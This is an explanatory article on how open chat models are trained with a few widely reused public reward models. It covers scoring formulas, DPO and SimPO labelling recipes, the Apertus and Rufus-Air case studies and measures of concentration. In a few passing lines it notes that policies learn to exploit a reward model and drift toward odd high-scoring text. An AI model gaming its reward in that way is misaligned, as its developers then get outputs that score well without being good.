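# How open chat models depend on a few public reward models

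## What is a public reward model, and how does it shape another model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a judgement of how good the answer is. A chat model starts out as a language model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers fine-tune it on example conversations, then need to know which of its own answers people would prefer. They need these judgements for hundreds of thousands of answers during a training run, faster than people can provide them. So developers collect a limited number of preferences, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of human judgements. When the preferences come from people and the scores guide the training, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

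A reward model is public when its developer releases the checkpoint, the saved model weights that others can download and run. Most public checkpoints are hosted on Hugging Face, a model hub where software can fetch them by name. A few of them get most of the use. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports 30-day download totals, looked up in late July 2026, for five well-regarded reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had 77,305 and ArmoRM had 42,101, though both date from 2024. The other three had between 84 and 634. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, since one automated job that fetches the same file every night adds 30 to the total.

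### From language model to scorer

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal representation of a text into a probability for every possible next token. To build a scalar reward model, which returns a single number and no written reasoning, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the reward head. Zhu, Frick and colleagues built their November 2023 checkpoint this way from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, according to its model card (description page), *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*. Their code feeds the prompt and the answer through the network together and reads the number at the final token, when the network has processed the whole exchange. The reward head has about four thousand weights, compared with nearly seven billion in the rest of the network.

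A fresh head produces meaningless numbers, so the model has to learn from preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, with scores $r$, it gives

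$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the first answer an 82% chance of being preferred ($1/(1+e^{-1.5}) \approx 1/1.22 \approx 0.82$). Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is small, about 0.20. If the annotator chose the second, the loss is about 1.70, and the update pushes the scores much harder, lowering the first and raising the second.

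In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained two models this way, making two passes over roughly 80,000 pairs. They also tried seven other loss functions on the larger model. None beat plain Bradley-Terry's average score on RewardBench, though the closest came within 0.1 points. RewardBench tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores the same model gives other answers. Scores from different reward models are not comparable. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured how much the score changed between male and female pronouns, and found an average change of 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for ArmoRM. They attributed the gap to the scale of the scores. A team that swaps one reward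 model for another has to retune every setting that depends on the size of the scores.

A reward model learns the preferences of whoever supplied its labels. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced the rankings used to train Starling-RM, and Zhu and colleagues warn that their model is probably biased towards GPT-4's preferences, including longer answers and certain formats. It also predicts human preferences imperfectly. A larger successor appeared in Nexusflow's *Starling* collection in March 2024. Zhu, Frick and colleagues compared the two models in *Starling-RM-34B*, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two anonymous answers. The original 7B model gave the users' choice the higher score 76.2% of the time, and the 34B model did so 80.7% of the time. Some of the 34B model's mismatches surely reflect disagreement among voters.

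### The main public families

Several widely used reward models do not use the single-score design. PairRM, for example, reads a prompt and two answers together and compares the answers, a method from *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023). *llm-blender 0.0.2* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2024) dates PairRM to November 2023. In LLM-Blender's sample code, a positive output means the first answer is better, and a negative output means the second is. PairRM has 0.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and reads at most 412 tokens of each answer, or a few paragraphs.

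NVIDIA's early Nemotron reward models return five scores for each answer. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues had people rate answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then trained the network to predict those ratings directly, without Bradley-Terry. A weighted sum combines the five scores into one. For the 340-billion-parameter version, the developers used weights of 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, so predicted verbosity counts against an answer. They found these weights by searching for the best RewardBench result, though helpfulness alone would have scored only one point lower. A later 70B model combines Bradley-Terry training with rating prediction, according to *nvidia/Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward-HF* (2024), a summary on the hosting site Featherless.

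ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe in its model card, takes this approach further. It predicts 19 attributes, uses a small gating network to weight them according to the prompt, and sums the results into one score. The design is meant to be interpretable, but it is only partly so. In the developers' demonstration, code complexity gets the largest weight, although the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful".

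ArmoRM started from another public reward model, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduced the newest family in the table in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They went back to single scores and plain Bradley-Terry training but used 26 million preference pairs.

| Reward model | Developer | Release | Base model | Size (parameters) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Jiang and colleagues, LLM-Blender project | Nov 2023 | DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.4B | Pairwise comparison |
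| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Zhu and colleagues, UC Berkeley | Nov 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7B | Single score |
| Starling-RM-34B | Zhu and colleagues, with Nexusflow | Mar 2024 | Yi-34B-Chat | 34B | Single score |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | sfairXC | Apr 2024 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8B | Single score |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | Wang and colleagues, RLHFlow | May 2024 | FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | 8B | 19 attributes, combined into one score |
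| Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM | Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA | Jun 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 70B | Five attributes |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Wang and colleagues, NVIDIA | Jun 2024 | Nemotron-4-340B | 340B | Five attributes |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | NVIDIA | Sep 2024 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70B | Single score |
| Skywork-Reward (version 1) | Liu and colleagues, Skywork AI | Sep–Oct 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct; Gemma-2-27B-it | 8B; 27B | Single score |
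| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Liu and colleagues, Skywork AI | Jul 2025 | Qwen3 and Llama 3 models | Eight models, 0.6B to 8B | Single score |

### Four ways into another project

Reinforcement learning makes the most direct use of a downloaded checkpoint. The chat model in training, known as the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process drifts towards odd text that happens to score well, so the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

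$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from that copy. On average, the logarithm equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, that answer's score drops by 0.3.

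The objective's known optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and score 2.0 and 0.5, the trained policy would write the better-scored one about 4.5 times as often as the other with $\beta$ at 1, and about twenty times as often with $\beta$ at 0.5. Any error in the scores passes through the same exponential. The training run takes in prompts, a starting policy and the reward model, which has to stay loaded throughout because every batch contains new answers to score. It produces new policy weights. The reward model is no longer needed after that, and the chat model's files need not identify which one its developers used. NVIDIA used its 70B reward model to train its own chat model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct.

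Best-of-n reranking changes no weights. The policy writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Only the ranking matters, so the scale of the scores has no effect. With sixteen candidates, each reply requires sixteen generations and sixteen scorings. A pairwise model such as PairRM would need 120 comparisons to try every pair, or 15 if the winner of each comparison is compared with the next candidate. Because reranking doesn't train the policy, the reward model must stay in the system for as long as the developer wants reranked answers, and replacing or deleting it changes the system's behaviour immediately.

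In the labelling role the reward model writes a dataset. For each prompt a developer samples several answers, scores them all, and stores the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The Magpie preference datasets, as Liu and colleagues describe them, arose in this way from five answers per prompt and ArmoRM's scores. The pairs then go into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without running a reward model during the update. DPO reads the optimum above backwards. If the best policy multiplies probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, then the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the shared term cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy and its frozen copy:

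$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model, trains on the same kind of pairs. Once the pairs are labelled, training no longer needs the reward model, unless the recipe is iterative and uses it to label new answers from each version of the policy. The dataset still contains the reward model's judgements, and other teams can train on it without downloading the reward model, so the model's download count doesn't include them.

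Filtering keeps the high-scoring part of an existing dataset. Liu and colleagues began with roughly 344,000 Magpie pairs and gave each pair the average of its two ArmoRM scores. They kept the top 30% of the mathematics pairs, the top 30% of the coding pairs and the top 10% of the rest, which left 59,539 pairs. While doing this, they found that ArmoRM often scored answers from an 8B Llama model higher than answers from the 70B models. They attributed this to a bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted 0.1 from every score in the 8B set and 0.05 from every score in one of the 70B sets to correct for it. They did not tune the size of these corrections.

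Ranking a whole dataset by reward score requires care because it compares scores across prompts. Bradley-Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't establish whether an answer scoring 3.0 on one prompt is better than one scoring 2.0 on another. ArmoRM's scores have a stronger basis for this comparison than most because its attributes come from absolute ratings. A related practice uses best-of-n to pick an answer to each prompt, then fine-tunes the policy on those answers. sfairXC lists this "iterative SFT" (supervised fine-tuning) among FsfairX's uses, along with PPO and iterative DPO. Once the data is filtered or the pairs are labelled, training no longer needs the reward model.

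### Why teams reuse a checkpoint

Developers reuse public reward models mostly because preference labels are expensive. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA's Wang and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators through the contractor Scale AI. At least three people rated every answer on all five attributes, and a fourth and fifth joined when the first three disagreed badly. Early agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.465 for helpfulness (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). It rose to 0.791 only after the team clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and deleted contested samples. They discarded about half of all annotations, which left 10,681 prompts with two rated answers each, a small dataset for the field. At three retained ratings per answer, that is about 64,000 ratings, so the project must have paid for roughly 128,000.

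By contrast, an 8B checkpoint takes up about 16 gigabytes and runs on a single good graphics card. Labels from a commercial model cost less than human labels, but the providers' terms forbid using their outputs to build competing models. A downloaded reward model can come with similar restrictions. Starling-RM's licence includes a condition against competing with OpenAI, and its developers describe the release as a research preview for non-commercial use.

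The other attraction is reproducibility. When a paper names a public checkpoint, any reader can rerun the scoring, and another team can change one part of the recipe while keeping the same reward model. Other teams can't reassemble a panel of annotators, and a company can alter or retire a commercial model at any time. Even with a public checkpoint, a rerun can reverse the preference between two nearly tied answers. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored identical inputs with a different batch size, up to 4.3% of decisions flipped on one test of stereotypes. On sentence pairs that differ in little more than a pronoun, between 2% and 20% flipped, depending on the model.

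## Which public reward models trained which open chat models?

Developers of open chat models often don't say which reward model they used. The table lists nine links that developers have documented in a technical report, research paper or model card. In three of them, one team built both models, and in the other six, the chat model's team downloaded a reward model that someone else had built. A team that builds both models knows what data went into the reward model and can retrain it after finding a fault, whereas an outside team uses the checkpoint as released.

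| Reward model | Chat model | Chat model's developer | Built by the same team? | Use | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha | Starling-LM-7B-alpha | UC Berkeley | Yes | Reinforcement learning | On top of OpenChat 3.5 |
| Starling-RM-34B | Starling-LM-7B-beta | Nexusflow | Yes | Reinforcement learning | On top of a later OpenChat 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct | NVIDIA | Yes | Reinforcement learning | On top of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct |
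| PairRM | Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO | Snorkel AI | No | Labelling | Three rounds of DPO |
| PairRM | Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO | Princeton | No | Labelling | SimPO |
| ArmoRM | Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO-v0.2; gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | Princeton | No | Labelling | SimPO |
| Nemotron-Multilingual-49B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, trained further | mR3 research team | No | Labelling | DPO, as a comparison run |
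| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Apertus 8B and 70B Instruct | Swiss AI Initiative | No | Labelling | QRPO, after supervised fine-tuning |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Rufus-Air | Amazon | No | Reinforcement learning | Last of eight stages |

This section leaves out best-of-n reranking because it doesn't train a model. It also leaves out filtering, because the ArmoRM-filtered pairs described earlier were used to train Skywork's reward models, not a chat model.

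### Chains within one team

The Starling project released its reward model and chat model together. In November 2023, the Berkeley team created Starling-LM-7B-alpha by further training an existing chat model, OpenChat 3.5, against Starling-RM-7B-alpha. In March 2024, the project and Nexusflow used the same method to train Starling-LM-7B-beta with the 34B reward model, which was almost five times the size of the chat model.

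NVIDIA's 70B chain follows the same pattern, with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the starting policy. Neither chain involves an outside team, but outsiders can build on the resulting chat models and inherit the reward model's influence without running it. Merging and further fine-tuning make that influence hard to trace. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), for example, describes two models for Southeast Asian languages that start from newer Nemotron models. The developers continued pretraining on regional text, then used supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's predictions on them. Neither fine-tuning on examples nor distillation requires a reward model, but if NVIDIA trained the starting weights against one, some of the preferences it encoded could remain.

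### Apertus

Apertus is a pair of fully open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, released in September 2025. It comes mainly from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre. Its final training stage used a public reward model for most prompts and a different method for the rest (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*).

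The team took prompts from the preference dataset behind OLMo 2, another fully open model, and dropped those with restrictive licences or crawling bans. They then used Qwen3-32B, a general chat model from Alibaba, to label prompts as controversial if a good answer depends on ideological commitments. Its labels matched 800 human labels 73% of the time, while pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 66% of the time. After adding more controversial prompts from two other datasets, the team had 380,537 non-controversial prompts and 72,698 controversial ones.

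Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the answers to the non-controversial prompts, which were 84% of all prompts. Five Llama and Qwen models generated eleven answers to each prompt, and Apertus, after supervised fine-tuning, generated ten more. This one downloaded checkpoint produced about eight million scores. For each prompt, the team then sampled two answers for training, one from those that scored above all ten of Apertus's own answers and one from those that scored below the 20th percentile of the ten.

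These pairs would suit DPO, which the team ran for comparison, but they used quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) for the released models. QRPO learns from how good each answer is instead of which of two answers is better. DPO needs pairs because of $Z$, the factor that rescales the best policy's probabilities to add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z$ directly, since that would mean averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over every answer the model could write. DPO compares two answers with the same $Z$, so it cancels out.

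QRPO makes $Z$ easy to compute by replacing the raw score with a rank. The quantile reward $R_q(x,y)$ is the share of reference answers to the same prompt that score no higher than $y$. For Apertus, the reference answers were the ten it had written itself. An answer that outscores nine of the ten gets 0.9. For answers drawn from the reference model, these ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 (apart from ties), whatever the raw scores look like, so the average becomes a simple integral:

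$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

Training minimizes the squared difference between the rank and the reward that the policy's probabilities imply:

$$\left( R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z_q - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^2$$

The loss reaches zero when the policy has changed an answer's probability by a factor of $e^{R_q/\beta}/Z_q$. The team divided $\beta$ by the length of each answer, which gave an average of about 0.03. At that value, an answer has to outrank roughly 89% of the reference answers before training raises its probability. For an answer that outranks all of them, the target is about 33 times the original probability.

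The loss uses only the ranks of the scores, so doubling every score or adding ten to each would not change it. Developers therefore don't have to retune when they change reward models, as they usually would, though a wrong ranking does as much damage as before. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that QRPO and DPO performed about equally well on the 8B model and that QRPO did better on the 70B model.

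The team did not rely on a public reward model for the controversial prompts. They argued that such models generally ignore the values of a specific population, and that people's preferences about chatbot answers vary substantially between countries. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, based on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about it. Agreement averaged 97.3%, excluding neutral responses. However, articles such as "Preventing Harm" are hard to oppose, and the survey did not test how the charter should settle a particular dispute.

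Qwen3-32B served as a language-model judge, a general chat model prompted to grade answers, in this case against the charter. It read the full charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9 without giving an explanation. The team averaged the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability Qwen3-32B gave each one, and then had it compare the five best answers in pairs. QRPO used the resulting scores and rankings in the same way as the reward model's scores. This part of the training therefore depended heavily on a different public checkpoint, since Qwen3-32B sorted the prompts, wrote some of the answers and judged the controversial ones, including its own.

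### Rufus-Air

Amazon's Rufus-Air, from September 2026, is a version of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight successive training stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. The last stage covers the open-ended quality of answers, which can't be checked automatically.

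Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the only reward model in that stage. The team chose an open reward model over an in-house one to keep the recipe reproducible. They placed the stage last because policies learn to exploit a reward model, and a late stage gives them less time to do so. The stage used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which raises the probability of answers that score above the average for their prompt. A length penalty lowers an overlong answer's score only if that score is positive.

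The team considered prompts from three public preference datasets and chose HH-RLHF, which Anthropic had released with human preference labels. They removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers, which left 75,815 of 112,052. They used only the prompts, not the human labels, and all the judgements came from Skywork's model. Any human feedback in this "RLHF" stage came indirectly, from the preference pairs that Liu and colleagues had used to train the reward model.

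On Arena-Hard v2, a test of difficult open-ended prompts, Rufus-Air's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers against those of an early GPT-4, so the gains don't merely reflect higher scores from the Skywork model used in training. Rufus-Air's creative writing win rate was still below the 60.3% that the official GLM-4.5-Air release achieved in the same evaluation. The benchmarks that the team monitored during the run moved by at most 1.3 points, but the score on Seal-0, a test of web search, fell from 54.0 before the stage to 51.4 after it.

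Chang and colleagues also report three negative findings, two of which concern the reward model's limits. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset had more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score its prompts reliably, and the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Instruction-following and tool-use prompts were unsuitable because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met a complex set of constraints. The third finding was that training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts damaged coding and instruction following, so the team added the filter.

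Because of these failures, Amazon used the reward model only for tone, conciseness and general helpfulness. It used automatic checks and language-model judges for tasks with clearer requirements. In the web-search stage the judge was Qwen3-32B, which Apertus had also used. Apertus and Rufus-Air therefore both relied on Skywork for the reward model and Alibaba for the judge.

Apertus and Rufus-Air were trained with different Skywork checkpoints. Liu and colleagues report that the Llama-based checkpoint used for Apertus averaged 85.8 across seven reward-model benchmarks, and the Qwen-based one used for Rufus-Air averaged 79.3.

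### Other national and multilingual models

The team behind Bielik, a Polish model, built its own scorers from Llama 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025). The scorers rated each answer from 0 to 10. The team discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than two points, swapped the labels when the rejected answer scored higher, and had annotators review the rest. This produced about 72,000 examples for a variant of DPO. The team also trained a Polish reward model and used it for PPO, but dropped PPO because it did no better than DPO.

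For Hebrew, *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes a model whose developers began DPO with nearly 300,000 preference pairs from Tülu 3, an open post-training project, and added pairs of their own. Some of the added pairs taught the model to answer in the language of the prompt after reading a web page in another language. Dicta reused Tülu 3's answers and labels as well as its prompts, so the model inherited the preferences of whoever or whatever had labelled them, whereas Apertus had taken only prompts from a public dataset and scored new answers to them.

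The reward models behind Singapore's SEA-LION v3 are hard to trace. *SEA-LION* (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a round of SimPO on a dataset called SEA-Preference, but it does not name the labeller and refers readers to a model card for the dataset's details. The team also merged the weights of other groups' chat models into its own. The Llama version includes Arcee's SuperNova-Lite, and the Gemma version includes a FuseChat model. Any reward model that shaped those models also had some influence on SEA-LION, but the merging recipe alone does not identify it.

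*mR3* (2025) contains the table's only use of a Nemotron reward model outside NVIDIA. It compares its own multilingual reward model with NVIDIA's Nemotron-Multilingual-49B by using each for DPO on the same Qwen3 chat model. The chat model started with a multilingual win rate of 39.1% and an English one of 49.1%. Training with NVIDIA's reward model raised these to 47.0% and 56.2%, while training with the *mR3* reward model raised them to 45.2% and 57.3%. The choice between the two made much less difference than using one at all. Because this was an experiment, it is weaker evidence of adoption than Apertus or Rufus-Air.

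Language may be one reason national projects look elsewhere. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reports that ArmoRM's average accuracy on RewardBench was 90.4% in English, but on translated versions it was 80.1% in Spanish, 78.9% in Italian, 71.5% in Korean and 69.6% in Chinese. Guessing would score 50%, so ArmoRM lost about half of its advantage over chance in Korean and Chinese. Newer reward models may do better, but a team working in a smaller language has good reason to test one before adopting it.

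Some developers avoid a dedicated reward model even for general chat. For *Ministral 3* (2026), the developers wrote a checklist for each prompt and used a language model to check every answer against it. The reward was the share of items the answer satisfied.

### How concentrated is the reuse?

The Herfindahl index is a standard measure of how concentrated a market is. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' shares:

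$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

If one supplier has the whole market, $H$ is 1. If four suppliers have a quarter each, $H$ is $4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. Dividing 1 by $H$ gives the number of equally used suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

The table has six outside links: two to PairRM, two to the Skywork V2 family, and one each to ArmoRM and Nemotron. The index is $(2/6)^2 + (2/6)^2 + (1/6)^2 + (1/6)^2 = 0.28$, equivalent to 3.6 equally used families. Counting the two Skywork checkpoints separately lowers it to 0.22. Counting by family is more informative for errors caused by shared training data, but the individual checkpoint matters if a file is replaced or corrupted.

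| What is counted | Index | Equivalent number of equally used suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Six outside links, by family | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Six outside links, by checkpoint | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Three outside links from 2025 and 2026, by family | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 30-day downloads of five reward models | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Citations of four of those models' technical reports | 0.27 | 3.8 |

These numbers come from a convenience sample of cases that developers documented and that are easy to find, which favours well-known reward models and unusually open teams. The sample is also tiny. Among the three outside links from 2025 and 2026, removing the *mR3* experiment would raise the index from 0.56 to 1, because both remaining projects used Skywork. Adding two projects that used two other reward models would instead lower it to 0.28. The sample is enough to show that separate organizations have adopted the Skywork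 family, but not to estimate the family's share of all open chat models.

Each link also has the same weight, whether it stands for a research run or a national model. Weighting links by number of users would give a better estimate of harm, but there are no comparable user counts for these models.

Download counts cover far more activity. The five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez examined had 120,561 downloads in 30 days, and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM accounted for 99% of these, giving an index of 0.53. The researchers selected the five partly for their popularity, so these counts, like the table of links, are not a census. The models' citation counts suggest a more even spread. The technical report behind InternLM2-7B-Reward had 417 citations, more than ArmoRM's 400 or Skywork's 318, though the model had only 634 downloads. The report also covers InternLM2's chat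 models, which probably explains much of the difference between its citations and the reward model's downloads.

Automated fetching inflates the download totals, while teams that reuse a labelled dataset don't appear in them. Apertus needed about eight million scores, but its developers could have obtained them all from one downloaded copy. The hub's total also excludes private copies and mirrors. It therefore can't be converted into a number of trained chat models.

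Downloads can show continued interest in a checkpoint. In a July 2025 press release, Skywork (2025) reported over 750,000 downloads in nine months for its first generation of reward models and the related datasets, or about 83,000 a month. A year later, a single checkpoint from that generation still had 77,305 downloads in 30 days. Skywork had long since released a successor of the same size, which averaged 85.8 on the seven benchmarks against 69.1 for the old one, but many users evidently had not switched. The downloads could come from old scripts, reruns of published experiments and new training projects, and the total doesn't separate them.

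### Why nobody has a complete list

A census would need every developer to record its reward model in a form that software can search. Hugging Face's standard metadata has fields for a model's base checkpoint and training datasets but none for its reward model, so developers have to disclose that in the text of the model card or in a report. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) notes that model cards may omit even the base checkpoint, which does have a field.

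Technical reports often don't fill the gap. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document alignment, calls the Llama 4 model card vague about the classifiers Meta used to select prompts and answers. For Llama 3, Meta described several cleaning steps but didn't make clear whether they applied to the reward-modelling data. Chang and colleagues similarly complain that developers' post-training reports disclose least about the details another team would need to repeat the work. A search of published reports will therefore miss an unknown number of links.

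Researchers have developed fingerprints to trace a model's origins without its developer's help. Wu and colleagues gave 32 open models the same 250 knowledge prompts and compared each model's 20 most probable next tokens. Models with the same base or the same training data shared more of these tokens. The researchers then tried to identify the base model behind each of five models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. The correct base ranked first for one model and second for the other four.

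*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared models' weights directly. Across more than 110 pairs of models, its method distinguished independently trained models from those in the same series or built on the same base. It also detected differences in post-training among models with a shared base, but these could come from the data, the algorithm or the reward model. The method does not identify which reward model a developer used.

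Reward models are harder to trace than base models because their weights never become part of the chat model. They leave evidence only in which answers the chat model has become more likely to write. DPO links an answer's reward to the log-ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, which suggests a test. An investigator with the weights from before and after training could compute this log-ratio for many answers and check which public reward model's scores match best.

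Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, and model merging or later training stages would weaken the match. Good reward models also agree on most answers, so the investigator would have to rely on the ones where they disagree. Developers often don't release the weights from just before the reward-model stage, and without them the log-ratios would also include the effects of every other stage.

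## How do iterative DPO and SimPO recipes use a public reward model to label data?

In five of the six documented cases where developers adopted an outside reward model, they used it to label preference pairs. Snorkel AI and the Princeton team followed nearly the same recipe, and later researchers have copied it.

### From prompts to preference pairs

The model card that Snorkel AI wrote for Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO gives the steps:

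1. Take 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ignore the answers that come with them.
2. Have the current policy, at first Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, write five answers to each prompt.
3. Rank the five answers with PairRM.
4. Mark the top answer as chosen and the bottom one as rejected, and drop the other three.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with DPO.
6. Repeat with the newly trained policy, for three rounds in total.

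Each round uses a different third of the roughly 60,000 prompts. Across the three rounds, the policy writes about 300,000 answers, and PairRM ranks them to produce 60,000 preference pairs without any human judgement.

PairRM compares only two answers at a time. To rank five, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, averaged each answer's results against all five. This always produces an order, even when the comparisons are inconsistent, for example when PairRM ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

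Repeating the process after each round of training keeps the data close to what the policy currently writes, since the old pairs may contrast answers it would no longer give. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran only one round. They sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, labelled them with PairRM and trained on the result.

### The reward model is missing from the loss

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities that the policy and its frozen copy give to the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. The SimPO loss is

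$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. SimPO drops the frozen copy and uses the policy's average log-probability per token, scaled by $\beta$. It also sets a target margin, $\gamma$, by which the chosen answer's scaled average should exceed the rejected answer's. In the first Llama 3 version, $\beta$ was 2.5 and $\gamma$ was 1.4, so the target difference in average log-probability was $1.4/2.5 = 0.56$. At that difference, a typical token in the chosen answer is about 1.75 times as probable as one in the rejected answer.

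Neither loss contains the reward model's score $r$. The scores affect training only by determining which answer becomes $y_c$ and which becomes $y_r$. If the reward model ranks a pair in the wrong order, the loss trains the policy to prefer the worse answer.

Labelling also discards the size of the score difference, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as a pair whose scores differ by 5. Because only the ranking matters, as in best-of-n, a team can easily replace the reward model by rescoring its stored answers with another checkpoint, without changing the training code.

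### Moving from PairRM to ArmoRM

Meng and colleagues made this replacement in July 2024. They relabelled their Llama-3-8B-Instruct data with ArmoRM and called the result version 0.2. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. The SimPO model's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, rose from 44.7% with PairRM's labels to 53.7% with ArmoRM's.

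Besides changing the labeller, Meng and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 2.5 to 10 and $\gamma$ from 1.4 to 3, which lowered the target lead from 0.56 to 0.30 per token. They kept the learning rate, batch size and maximum length the same. Settings like these can matter as much as the labels. When the team later halved the learning rate for version 0.2, the win rate fell to 44.6%, erasing the whole gain.

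The team also trained the same starting model with eight losses other than SimPO, and all eight scored higher with ArmoRM's labels, which is stronger evidence that the labels matter. DPO rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. Gains ranged from 1.0 to 11.2 points and averaged 7.2 across all nine methods, including SimPO. The standard deviation of each score was about 1.4 points, so noise could explain the smallest gain but not the overall pattern. ArmoRM probably accounts for most of SimPO's nine-point gain, though its exact share can't be determined from this comparison.

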